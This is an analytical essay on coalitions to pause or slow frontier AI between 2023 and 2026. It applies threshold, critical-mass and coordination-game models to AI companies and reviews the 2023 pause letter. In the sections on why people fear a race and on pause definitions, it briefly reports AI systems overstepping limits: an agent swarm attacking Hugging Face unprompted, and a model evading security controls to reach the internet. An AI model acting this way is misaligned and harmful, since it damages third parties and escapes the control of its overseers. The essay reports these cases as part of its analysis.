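# Coalitions to pause frontier AI, and how expectations about who else will join decide their fate

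## The calls to pause, slow or prohibit frontier AI

Since March 2023, scientists, campaigners, employees of AI companies and, more recently, the heads of those companies have called for pausing, slowing or banning the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems. The proposals differ in what they would stop, for how long, and who would have to agree. Most ask several companies or countries to act together, because hardly any are willing to stop alone.

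### Who builds frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training is a long computation that adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model to improve its answers and actions. It starts with pre-training on very large collections of text and other data, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards success.

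Lawmakers need a threshold they can measure, and California's legislators chose computing power. *California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year counts as "large" and has further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Because the computing threshold is fixed while capabilities rise, a company can cross it and still be well behind the leaders.

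In late 2026 a handful of American companies lead the development of frontier AI. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, makes the Claude models. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that these two dominate and that the others will find it hard to catch up. The others include Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, which now also goes by SpaceXAI. Some younger companies, such as Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, employ well-known researchers from the older ones. Journalists often call all these companies "frontier labs", as ABC News does in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Chinese companies also train large models, and observers disagree about how far behind they are.

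### Why people fear a race

The American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, so a company that spends an extra season on safety tests can fall behind. The companies also have a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, in what The Business Times calls the biggest initial offering in history. OpenAI is preparing its own offering but has postponed it while it works on safety.

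Employees of AI companies describe the same pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that 1,386 of them have signed, describes each company and each country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment beneath the letter that nobody is willing to stop alone, so the only way to slow the race is to coordinate.

Two developments in 2026 led company heads to say something similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In its full form, a model would build better versions of itself without human guidance, and Amodei worries that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He also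 pointed to an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, though they did little damage. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults might take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, fears both that humanity will lose control to AI and that one person, company or country will gain extraordinary power through it, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Competition may reduce the second danger. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

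Critics outside the companies mostly share the fear of losing control, and many of them hold the companies responsible for it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, wrote in 2023 of an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy of being a leading company so that its safety practices will spread to rivals, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz argues that this also draws rivals into racing towards more powerful systems, and that the safety practices at the "top" are still woefully inadequate.

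Many people who fear an AI race also worry about falling behind in it. Amodei does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and according to ABC News, the White House does not want the United States to lose its lead over China. Some of those calling for restraint also expect AI to bring enormous benefits, including cures for major diseases, and consider delay a drawback.

### Pause, pacing and prohibition

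A pause temporarily stops the training of models above some level of capability. The clearest example is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Work on less powerful systems could continue. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explain that the letter did not seek to ban all AI research or withdraw products already on sale.

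Pacing means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve, without stopping training. Amodei defines it as giving companies adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, and Altman likewise says that he does not mean "stopping". For example, Lotz (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will train a model that advances the frontier and then wait 14 days before using it in research on making future models more capable, which slightly delays each generation's contribution to the next.

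A prohibition is a ban on developing a named kind of system until stated conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Unlike a six-month pause, it has no end date, and it would be permanent if either condition were never met.

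Actual decisions can fall between these definitions. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. In November Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei presented as part of his case for pacing. Both decisions looked like a pause because they stopped some training for a time, but neither bound anyone else.

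People in this debate distinguish between pausing and slowing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers must slow down. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, so that governments gain time to negotiate an international slowdown.

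### The main calls, 2023 to 2026

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement about how seriously the world should take the risk of extinction from AI. The statement does not call for pausing, slowing or prohibiting frontier AI.

| Date | Event | What it asked for or announced |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute's pause letter | A pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 |
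| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety's extinction statement | That the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence | A prohibition on superintelligence until two conditions hold |
| 28 July 2026 | Employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* | US support for an international effort to develop the tools for pacing |
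| 12 September 2026 | Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Pacing in three steps: evaluators inside companies, coordination among democracies, then global coordination |
| 30 November 2026 | Proposals from Anthropic (Amodei) and OpenAI | Anthropic: a delayed training run and principles for legislation. OpenAI: limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and shared safety standards |

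The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, but press coverage such as Fortune's (2023) followed on 29 March, when the letter had more than 1,100 signers. The institute's list of open letters dates the superintelligence statement 22 September 2025, although the public launch came in October.

### Who would have to act

These calls address four groups: the public, employees, companies and governments. The groups differ in size and in what a member must give up or risk to take part.

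The public is by far the largest group, and taking part requires little effort from each person. Signing an online statement takes a minute, and joining a march takes a day. One more signature changes very little, so campaigners need a great many. The pause letter has gathered more than 31,000. Members of the public can also pursue the same goal by voting, though this is slower.

Frontier developers have thousands of employees and need their knowledge and skills, so even a few of them can have considerable influence. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* put few employees in open conflict with their managers, because Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it too. Resigning is a much greater sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about the danger to humanity, days before the heads of several companies said that development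 should slow.

The decisions of perhaps half a dozen companies would determine whether frontier AI development slows, and each has a great deal to lose by going first. OpenAI says that its September stop set it back competitively. Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Still, a company can act quickly because its chief executive can postpone a training run without waiting for a legislature.

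The governments of the United States and China matter most, because either could bind every developer on its own territory by law, which no company can do to its rivals. But a government that slowed its own industry would risk losing a lead that it regards as a matter of national power. President Donald Trump rejected the September proposals, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports, while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called them an attempt to hold back China's AI. In December Trump's adviser David Sacks described Amodei's plan for legislation as regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's summary of an Axios report.

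Each group often waits for another to act. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* addressed their request to the US government. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Companies look to one another and to lawmakers. OpenAI wants common standards so that developers that spend more time on safety do not lose out to those that spend less. Amodei thinks some useful kinds of coordination between rivals raise legal difficulties and will need government support. Altman replied in September that companies could start on safety without an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

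Elected governments pay attention to their voters as well as to other governments. The Business Times judged that growing public concern, together with large Democratic gains in the November 2026 midterm elections, had made safety legislation in the United States more likely. The public takes some of its cues from experts and well-known figures. The stated aim of the Statement on Superintelligence is to create "common knowledge" of how many of these people oppose a rush to superintelligence, meaning that everybody knows it and knows that the others know it too. Someone who privately wants a ban may sign or speak up only after learning how many others want one.

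People who are waiting for one another may act if they expect others to, which proves the expectation right, or do nothing if they expect nobody else to act. Between March 2023 and December 2026, when did these expectations help the efforts to pause, slow or prohibit frontier AI, and when did they hold them back?

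## How joining depends on how many others are expected to join

Long before anyone proposed pausing AI, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), set out a theory of yes-or-no choices whose costs and benefits depend on how many other people make the same choice. Its main example is riots, in which a person in a large crowd runs less risk of arrest than one acting alone. Granovetter meant the theory to cover strikes, voting, migration and the spread of new products as well.

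In this theory, a person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before the benefits of joining exceed the costs for that person. (The computing threshold in California's law is unrelated.) "Instigators" have a threshold of zero and act even when nobody else does, and people who would never join have a threshold of 100%. Two people can have the same threshold for different reasons. One AI researcher may wait for 500 colleagues to sign a letter because she fears for her job, and another because he doubts the danger and would take 500 signatures as evidence of it.

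### A crowd of one hundred

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. This is a cascade, in which each person who joins raises the number of participants to the next person's threshold.

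Suppose someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1. The instigator still breaks the window, but everyone else now has a threshold of at least 2, so nobody joins and the riot stalls at one participant. The average threshold in the two crowds differs by only a hundredth of a person, yet newspapers would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what their group does. By the same reasoning, a small protest against AI is weak evidence that few people wanted to protest. Macy and Evtushenko write in *Threshold Models Revised* that Granovetter shifted attention from the average level of interest in a group to its distribution.

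The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at or below x, and let r be the share who have joined so far. If 60% have joined, then in the next period everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will have joined, so the new share is F(60%). Joining therefore continues until it reaches a share at which

r = F(r).

In the first crowd F(0) is 1%, F(1%) is 2%, F(2%) is 3%, and the process runs all the way to 100%. In the second crowd F(1%) is still 1%, so the process stops there. But the second crowd would also stay at 100% if it got there. If any one of the 99 bystanders had broken a window by mistake, the two people with threshold 2 would have joined, and then everybody else.

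The uniform spread of thresholds is artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with 100 people, keeping the average threshold at 25 and varying only the spread. While the standard deviation stays below about 12.2, the riot stops at around six people or fewer. Just above that value, nearly all 100 people join. A slightly wider spread gives a few more people low thresholds, and when they join, the riot grows past the point where it would otherwise have stopped.

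Luck also affects whether people join. Suppose a city has thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99%, and crowds of 100 form in it at random. About 37% of these crowds contain no instigator, and another 14% contain one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1%. So roughly half of the crowds produce one rioter or none, although the city's opinions never change. Luck matters more in smaller groups. Five people drawn at random from the same city would include no instigator about 95% of the time. There are so few frontier developers that whether any of them is willing to go first may depend on the character of one or two founders.

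### Critical mass and expectations

The economist Thomas Schelling reached similar conclusions at about the same time, and his name for the turning point, critical mass, is now an everyday term. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), quoted in Marwell and Oliver's *The critical mass and the problem of collective action* (1993), he compared social behaviour to an atomic pile, which needs a minimum amount of fissionable material to sustain a chain reaction. The critical mass in the second of Granovetter's crowds is two people, but in real cases nobody knows it in advance. The research summary *Creating Critical Mass* contrasts economic theories, in which established conventions are highly stable, with a model from physics in which a committed 10% can change a whole population.

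According to Krauth's *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Granovetter started from zero participation and asked where joining would end, while Schelling looked for every level of participation that could sustain itself and found that there may be several. The difference matters because people can act on expected participation, the number of others they believe will take part, as well as on the participation they see.

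Consider five frontier developers, each choosing between slowing down and racing on.

| Developer | Others it needs | If it counts only those already slowing | If it expects the other four to slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Slows | Slows |
| B | 2 | Races | Slows |
| C | 2 | Races | Slows |
| D | 3 | Races | Slows |
| E | 4 | Races | Slows |

Suppose there are five frontier developers. Developer A will slow down whatever the others do, and each of the other four will slow down only if at least two others do. If each developer reacts only to what it sees, A slows down and the other four carry on. If each expects the rest to slow down, all five do, and their expectations prove correct. Both outcomes are stable, because no single developer has a reason to change its decision. The companies' preferences are the same in both cases, but an observer who saw only the first outcome would probably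 conclude that four of the five did not care about safety.

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, discussed a real case with the same structure. A hockey player told Newsweek in 1969 that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he went without one "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Schelling wrote that when people make such a choice once and for all, it is enough for everyone to expect everyone else to choose well, and communication alone may create that expectation. Changing an established bad habit is harder because nobody wants to switch first, so several people have to organise and switch together.

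AI companies are in the harder position because they are already racing, but a small coordinated step can be enough to change that. If B and C agree to slow on the same day, each has the two others it needs. D then sees three companies slowing and joins them, so E sees four.

### Assurance problem or prisoner's dilemma?

Raising a company's confidence that its rivals will slow down helps only if the company would want to slow down once it was sure they would. Two small games show a case where it would and a case where it would not. In each, two companies choose at the same time whether to slow down, and each cell gives the first company's payoff, then its rival's. A payoff covers everything the company cares about, including safety. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

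| Assurance problem | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Company races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In an assurance problem, each actor prefers to join if the others do, and to hold back if they do not. Suppose that for each of two companies, slowing together is worth 4, racing while the rival slows is worth 3, both racing is worth 2, and slowing alone is worth 0. If p is the probability that the rival slows, slowing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so slowing is better when p is above 2/3. A company that is 70% sure its rival will slow therefore slows, and one that is 60% sure races, although both have the same preferences. Game theorists also call this game a stag hunt, and *Beyond Dominance and Nash* traces it to the philosophers Jean-Jacques Rousseau and David Hume.

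| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Company races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The second table differs from the first only in that racing alone is now worth 5. Racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, and slowing would be better only if p were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. So a company races whatever it believes about its rival. Both companies end up with 2, when they could have had 4 by both slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each actor prefers not to cooperate whatever the others do.

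The change from one game to the other is gradual. As the payoff from racing alone rises from 3 to 3.5, the confidence a company needs that its rival will slow rises from 67% to 80%. At 4, the company would be indifferent even if it were certain. The confidence it needs also depends on its payoff from slowing alone. In the first table, raising that payoff from 0 to 1 lowers the required confidence from 67% to 50%. A company could get some of this protection by slowing in short steps that it can reverse as soon as a rival races.

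Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, published in July 2026, calls the position of the AI companies "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables, since in both, slowing together beats racing together and slowing alone is the worst outcome. The tables differ in whether a company would keep racing if it knew that its rivals had stopped, and Axios' account leaves this open. A chief executive who thinks that racing alone would still risk losing control of AI may be in the first table, while one who thinks that a few months' lead would settle the contest for good is more likely in the second.

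The companies may have different payoffs. Suppose one has the payoffs in the first table but thinks its rival may have those in the second, which would make the rival race regardless. If it puts the chance of that at more than one in three, its confidence that the rival will slow must be below 2/3, so it races too. An outsider would then see two companies racing and could not tell which of them would have preferred to stop.

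This is why a conditional commitment, a promise to act if named others act too, is hard to judge from its wording. The same promise can come from a company in an assurance problem, which will want to keep it once its rivals have acted, or from one in a prisoner's dilemma, which will want to break it. Schelling distinguished situations in which a better outcome sustains itself once people confidently expect it from those that need coercion, an enforceable contract or some way of making everybody's choice conditional on everybody else's. Verification, which lets outsiders check that companies are keeping a promise to slow down, would help in both. In an assurance problem, it makes companies more confident that the others are keeping the promise. In a prisoner's dilemma, it lets somebody catch and punish those who cheat, and it has little effect without the punishment.

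With more than two players, the prisoner's dilemma is less hopeless than the table suggests. Schelling defined k as the size of the smallest group whose members do better by restraining themselves than if nobody did, even though outsiders benefit without restraining themselves. Three companies that slowed together might all be better off than in a full race, even if they resented a fourth that did not. The arrangement would still need enforcement, because each of the three would do better still by leaving it. Schelling also showed that changing only the number of players can change the kind of game. In one of his diagrams, removing part of the population turns a game with a good self-sustaining outcome into a prisoner's dilemma, because too few people remain for joining to become the better choice for each of them.

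### When companies are unsure what their rivals know

The assurance table has two stable outcomes but gives no basis for expecting one over the other. Economists can narrow this down with global games, models in which each player has a slightly different and slightly inaccurate picture of the situation. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the method with an investment example that works equally well for slowing down.

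Let θ stand for how strong the case for slowing is. A company gets 0 if it races, θ if both companies slow, and θ − 1 if it slows alone. When both companies know θ exactly, each slows if θ is above 1 and races if θ is below 0, whatever the other does. If θ is between 0 and 1, the game is an assurance problem, in which each company does best by matching the other, so both may slow or both may race.

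Now suppose that each company has only its own estimate of θ, with a small random error. If a company's estimate is barely above 0, its rival's may well be below 0, in which case the rival will certainly race. Slowing is then too risky, so this company races as well. Its rival can follow the same reasoning, so a company with a slightly higher estimate should also race, and the region of certain racing spreads upwards from 0. By the same reasoning in reverse, the region of certain slowing spreads downwards from 1. The two regions meet at 1/2, where a company thinks its rival is equally likely to slow or race and is indifferent between slowing and racing. Companies with higher estimates slow, and those with lower estimates race.

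Morris and Shin stress that this holds however small the errors are, so even a "grain of doubt" about the other player has large consequences. Levin (2006) points out in *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty* that both players would gain from taking the risky action together whenever θ is above 0, but they do so only when it is above 1/2.

Levin's general rule for two players is that, with a little uncertainty, each picks the action that would be best if the other chose by coin toss. In the assurance table above, slowing would then be worth 2 on average and racing 2.5, so both companies race, although both know that slowing together would be better. The rule applies only if, whatever the rival did, slowing would be best in some conceivable circumstances and racing would be best in others. That seems a fair assumption about AI, since one can imagine both an undeniable catastrophe and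 a complete false alarm. Harrison, in *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, reports that this way of choosing between outcomes has strong experimental support. But those experiments use simple games, and I would not treat the rule as a forecast of what a particular chief executive will do when running a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The theory also explains the weight people give to public announcements. Central bankers sometimes move markets by repeating what everybody already knew. Morris and Shin argue that reacting to such statements can be rational, because each listener learns from a public statement what the other listeners have heard. Levin works through a model in which people want both to be right about the world and to act as others act. Suppose the two aims matter equally, and each person has one private and one public source of equal accuracy. Their best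 guess about the world gives each source half the weight, but their action gives the public source two thirds.

For the same reason, a joint statement by several AI companies, or a widely repeated forecast that nobody will stop, could change behaviour more than its content would justify. Giving public information this extra weight does harm when the information is poor. Levin shows that when people care mainly about matching one another, a small improvement in a bad public source can leave them worse off on average, because they abandon better information of their own. He also notes that a public source can restore the shared knowledge that the uncertainty had removed. Both stable outcomes may then return, and expectations would again determine which one occurs.

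### Where a handful of companies breaks the assumptions

The simple threshold model assumes that thresholds stay fixed, everybody can see who has joined, and nobody who has joined leaves. Granovetter knew that all three assumptions could fail. He also assumed that people either join or don't, but a company can slow down by 14 days or by six weeks, and its rivals may disagree about whether that counts as joining.

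He claimed only that thresholds often stay fixed long enough for a group's behavior to settle. A person's threshold for joining a riot applies only to that riot, and it can change midway if the police arrive. AI companies had plenty of time to change their minds between 2023 and 2026. An accident such as the attack on Hugging Face may lower a company's threshold by making racing look more dangerous, and a coming share offering may raise it by making delay more expensive.

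Some ways of joining are easier for others to see. Schelling observed that a person who resigns in protest cannot help being seen, while somebody with a loaded gun can show it or hide it. Employees' resignations and published signatures are easy to count, but a training run takes place inside a company's data centres, so rivals mostly have to rely on the company's announcements to know whether it has paused. Joining can also stall when support is hidden. Granovetter's example was family planning in Korean villages, where women who adopted it might keep quiet, so others held back without knowing that enough women had already adopted it to meet their thresholds. Workers who privately favour a pause may be in the same position.

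The third assumption fits breaking a window better than pausing a training run, because a company can restart the run. Suppose all five developers in the earlier example have slowed, and then B goes back to racing. E needs four others, so it leaves next. D now has only A and C, so it leaves too. Then C leaves, and A is alone again. The result would be the same if the others merely expected B to refuse to slow.

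Some companies might join at one level of participation and leave at a higher one. Granovetter gives the example of diners who avoid a restaurant when it is empty and also when it is packed. Schelling described whalers who gain more from breaking a catch limit as more of the others respect it. In AI, the last company still racing would have no competitors at the frontier, so the temptation to leave could be strongest when almost every company had joined. Participation might then rise and fall without settling.

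A further difficulty is that there are so few companies. In a crowd of thousands, nobody expects to change the outcome alone, so it is reasonable to treat each person as reacting to the total, but each of five developers knows that the others are watching it. If B knew everyone's threshold and knew that rivals would respond quickly, it could slow down when only A had done so. C would then follow, then D and E, and B would soon have more than the two companions it wanted. A stall among a few well-informed companies therefore needs another explanation, such as doubt about the others' real thresholds, slow responses, or a fear that even a few weeks alone would be too damaging.

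Companies also don't count one another equally. Granovetter allowed for unequal weights with the example of a person who gives friends twice the weight of strangers and has a threshold of 50%. When 48 of 100 people are rioting, an equal count would keep this person out. But if 20 of the 100 are friends, and 15 of those friends are rioting, the weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Anthropic presumably gives more weight to OpenAI than to a company far behind, so which companies have slowed may matter more than how many.

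### What would count for the model, and against it

The most direct evidence for the model would be an actor that states a condition in advance, holds back while others have not met it, and joins soon after they do. The case would be stronger if the evidence about the dangers of AI had not changed in the meantime. Further evidence would be people who had long agreed with a demand but acted on it only after learning how many others agreed.

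Simultaneous action alone is weak evidence that people are influencing one another. Granovetter took up the sociologist Max Weber's example of people on a street who all open their umbrellas at once because it has started to rain. Companies that tighten their safety rules in the week after an accident may likewise be responding to the accident rather than to one another. The order of events can help separate the two explanations, since a company that acts before its rivals, and would have done so without them, is responding to the accident.

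Granovetter considered the model effectively falsified where nearly all thresholds are 0% or 100%, because then hardly anyone's behaviour depends on anyone else's. For AI, this would mean that nearly every company either stops for its own reasons or refuses to stop whatever its rivals do. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would refuse in this way, regardless of what it says in public.

It is harder to explain why a company does not act even after its stated condition is met. It may have misdescribed its threshold, or its threshold may have risen since. Anyone who always chooses the second explanation can fit the model to any outcome, so the conditions that companies wrote down beforehand are much better evidence than the reasons they gave later.

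Granovetter saw a similar circularity in measuring thresholds. Giving the tenth person to join a threshold of nine only restates the order in which people joined. David Dozier, in a 1977 dissertation that Granovetter describes, tried to avoid this using records of family planning in 23 Korean villages. He used 18 villages to estimate how women's thresholds depended on their characteristics, then predicted how many women would adopt family planning in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, his predictions were worse than those of ordinary statistical methods. When they explained more than half, his predictions were far better, and many were almost exactly right. Granovetter urged caution because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their choices.

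Nobody can repeat that test on frontier developers, because there is no second group of them on which to check the predictions. Open letters and protests come closer to allowing it, because they involve many people, happen repeatedly, and sometimes leave a record of who joined and when.

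## The 2023 pause letter and its condition that all key actors stop

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked every company able to train a more powerful model to stop at the same time. None of them publicly agreed. Campaigners blamed the race between the companies, but Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic was in that race, later wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 anyway.

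### What the letter asked for

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote *Pause Giant AI Experiments* with advice from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Most signers did not help draft the letter and learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. The letter called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

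The Future of Life Institute proposed that AI labs and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts would audit the results. Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, establish liability for harm from AI and fund safety research.

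The Future of Life Institute also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. The institute replied that this point had come. OpenAI's statement resembled a conditional commitment, but it included no date or test for deciding when the point had been reached, so the company could continue to believe that it had not.

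### A threshold set at everyone

The pause had to include "all key actors", but nobody had defined that group. The institute described it as a very small pool of companies but published no list, and no organisation was responsible for collecting promises or announcing that everyone had joined. Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the letter also left open how anyone would verify a pause or measure a model's power. Two days later the institute suggested measuring the amount of computation in a training run. Companies could then have identified which runs to stop, but someone would still have had to check that they had stopped them.

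Suppose all five developers in the earlier example were like E, which slows down only if the other four do. Either nobody slowing down or everybody slowing down would then be stable, and the group could not get from one to the other a company at a time. Like the hockey players without helmets, they would have to change together, because four willing companies would still wait for the fifth.

Requiring every company to stop also makes small doubts add up. Suppose a company thinks that each of its four rivals is 90% likely to stop, and that they decide independently. The chance that all four stop is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If one rival that keeps racing does as much damage as four, this is just short of the two-thirds confidence needed in the assurance problem described earlier, so the company would go on training. Assuming independence is pessimistic, because companies watch one another and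 a joint announcement by two would make the others more likely to follow. But the letter came with no arrangement for such an announcement.

The condition that all key actors stop was meant to protect cautious companies, since a partial pause might have handed the lead to whichever company cared least about safety. It also gave each company a respectable reason to wait for the others. The Future of Life Institute could instead have named three companies and proposed that a pause begin on the day all three had signed. That pause would have been weaker, but everyone could have seen whether the condition had been met.

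The letter proposed a government moratorium to deal with holdouts, since a government can compel a company that will not volunteer. Governments were to step in if companies failed to act "quickly", another term the letter left undefined. The moratorium also depended on governments being willing to act, alone or together, and none imposed one.

### Who signed and who refused

Kahn's report of 29 March lists several company heads among the signers. Elon Musk, who now runs xAI, signed as head of Tesla. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, known for its image generator, and Connor Leahy ran an AI lab called Conjecture. By 31 March the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives among the signers, but Stability AI, Conjecture and xAI did not then have language models near GPT-4's level. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not commented when Kahn's article appeared. A spokesperson for Anthropic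 told him that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety, but did not commit the company to anything.

The refusals came over the next two weeks. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who heads Landing AI, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" on the day the story broke. He saw valuable new uses of AI in education, healthcare and food. He thought only governments could enforce a pause, and he opposed that because they would be stopping a technology they did not understand.

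In an interview on 3 April 2023, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said he did not understand "who they're saying could stop", whether every country would agree, or why anyone should stop (Rigby, *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'*). His first two questions were about the letter's condition that all key actors stop, while the third would have remained even if everyone had been ready to sign. In May, he added that he was scared of the technology falling into the wrong hands (Bove, 2023, *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research*).

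Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told the Australian Financial Review on 6 April that a pause would "simply benefit China". He wanted the industry to meet as soon as possible to agree on safeguards, and he thought people might even be understating the dangers. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (Prakash, 2023) also reported that Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, would not comply and preferred regulation.

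Sam Altman responded to the letter at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 13 April. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he said that it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Business Insider reports that he agreed with parts of it, and that he mentioned that OpenAI had taken more than six months to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. OpenAI had delayed releasing a finished model, whereas the institute wanted companies to delay training the next one.

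Some critics outside the industry also rejected the letter, for nearly opposite reasons. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought it fed AI hype and that the real harms were concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural environment. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that it would benefit the companies it was supposed to restrain.

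### Whether anyone paused

No frontier developer announced a pause in response to the letter. OpenAI came closest to doing what it asked, though by Altman's account for its own reasons. At MIT he said that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and that "We are not and won't for some time," according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's CEO Says Company Isn't Training GPT-5 and 'Won't For Some Time'*. On 16 May he told a US Senate subcommittee under oath that OpenAI had no plans to start within the next six months. That period ran until mid-November, while the letter's six months ended in late September.

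If OpenAI kept to those plans, it did not train GPT-5 at any point in the period. But Altman was describing a schedule that the company could change at any time and outsiders could not check. His statement also covered only one model. At the same MIT event, he said that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways (AIwire, *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models*, 2023). A pause defined by the size of training runs might not have covered some of that work.

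Google carried on, with its newly formed Google DeepMind team building a model called Gemini. In *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), The Decoder expected Gemini to become Google's most powerful system later that year. An outsider counting participants in the pause in the autumn of 2023 would have found that OpenAI happened not to be training its next flagship model, while Google was.

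In *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the U.S. Senate's record of the hearing, Altman proposes an agency to license any effort above a certain level of capability, tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits, instead of a pause. The institute's letter had also called for regulators and audits, so the two sides agreed on much besides stopping. Senator Cory Booker told the hearing that there was "no way to stop this moving forward", which suggests how far the letter's fallback, a government moratorium, was from happening.

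### What company heads told Max Tegmark in private

Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told the Guardian that he had not expected it to stop the companies, because competition had become too intense. He said that many corporate leaders had told him privately they wanted a pause, but that they were trapped in a "race to the bottom" and no company could pause alone.

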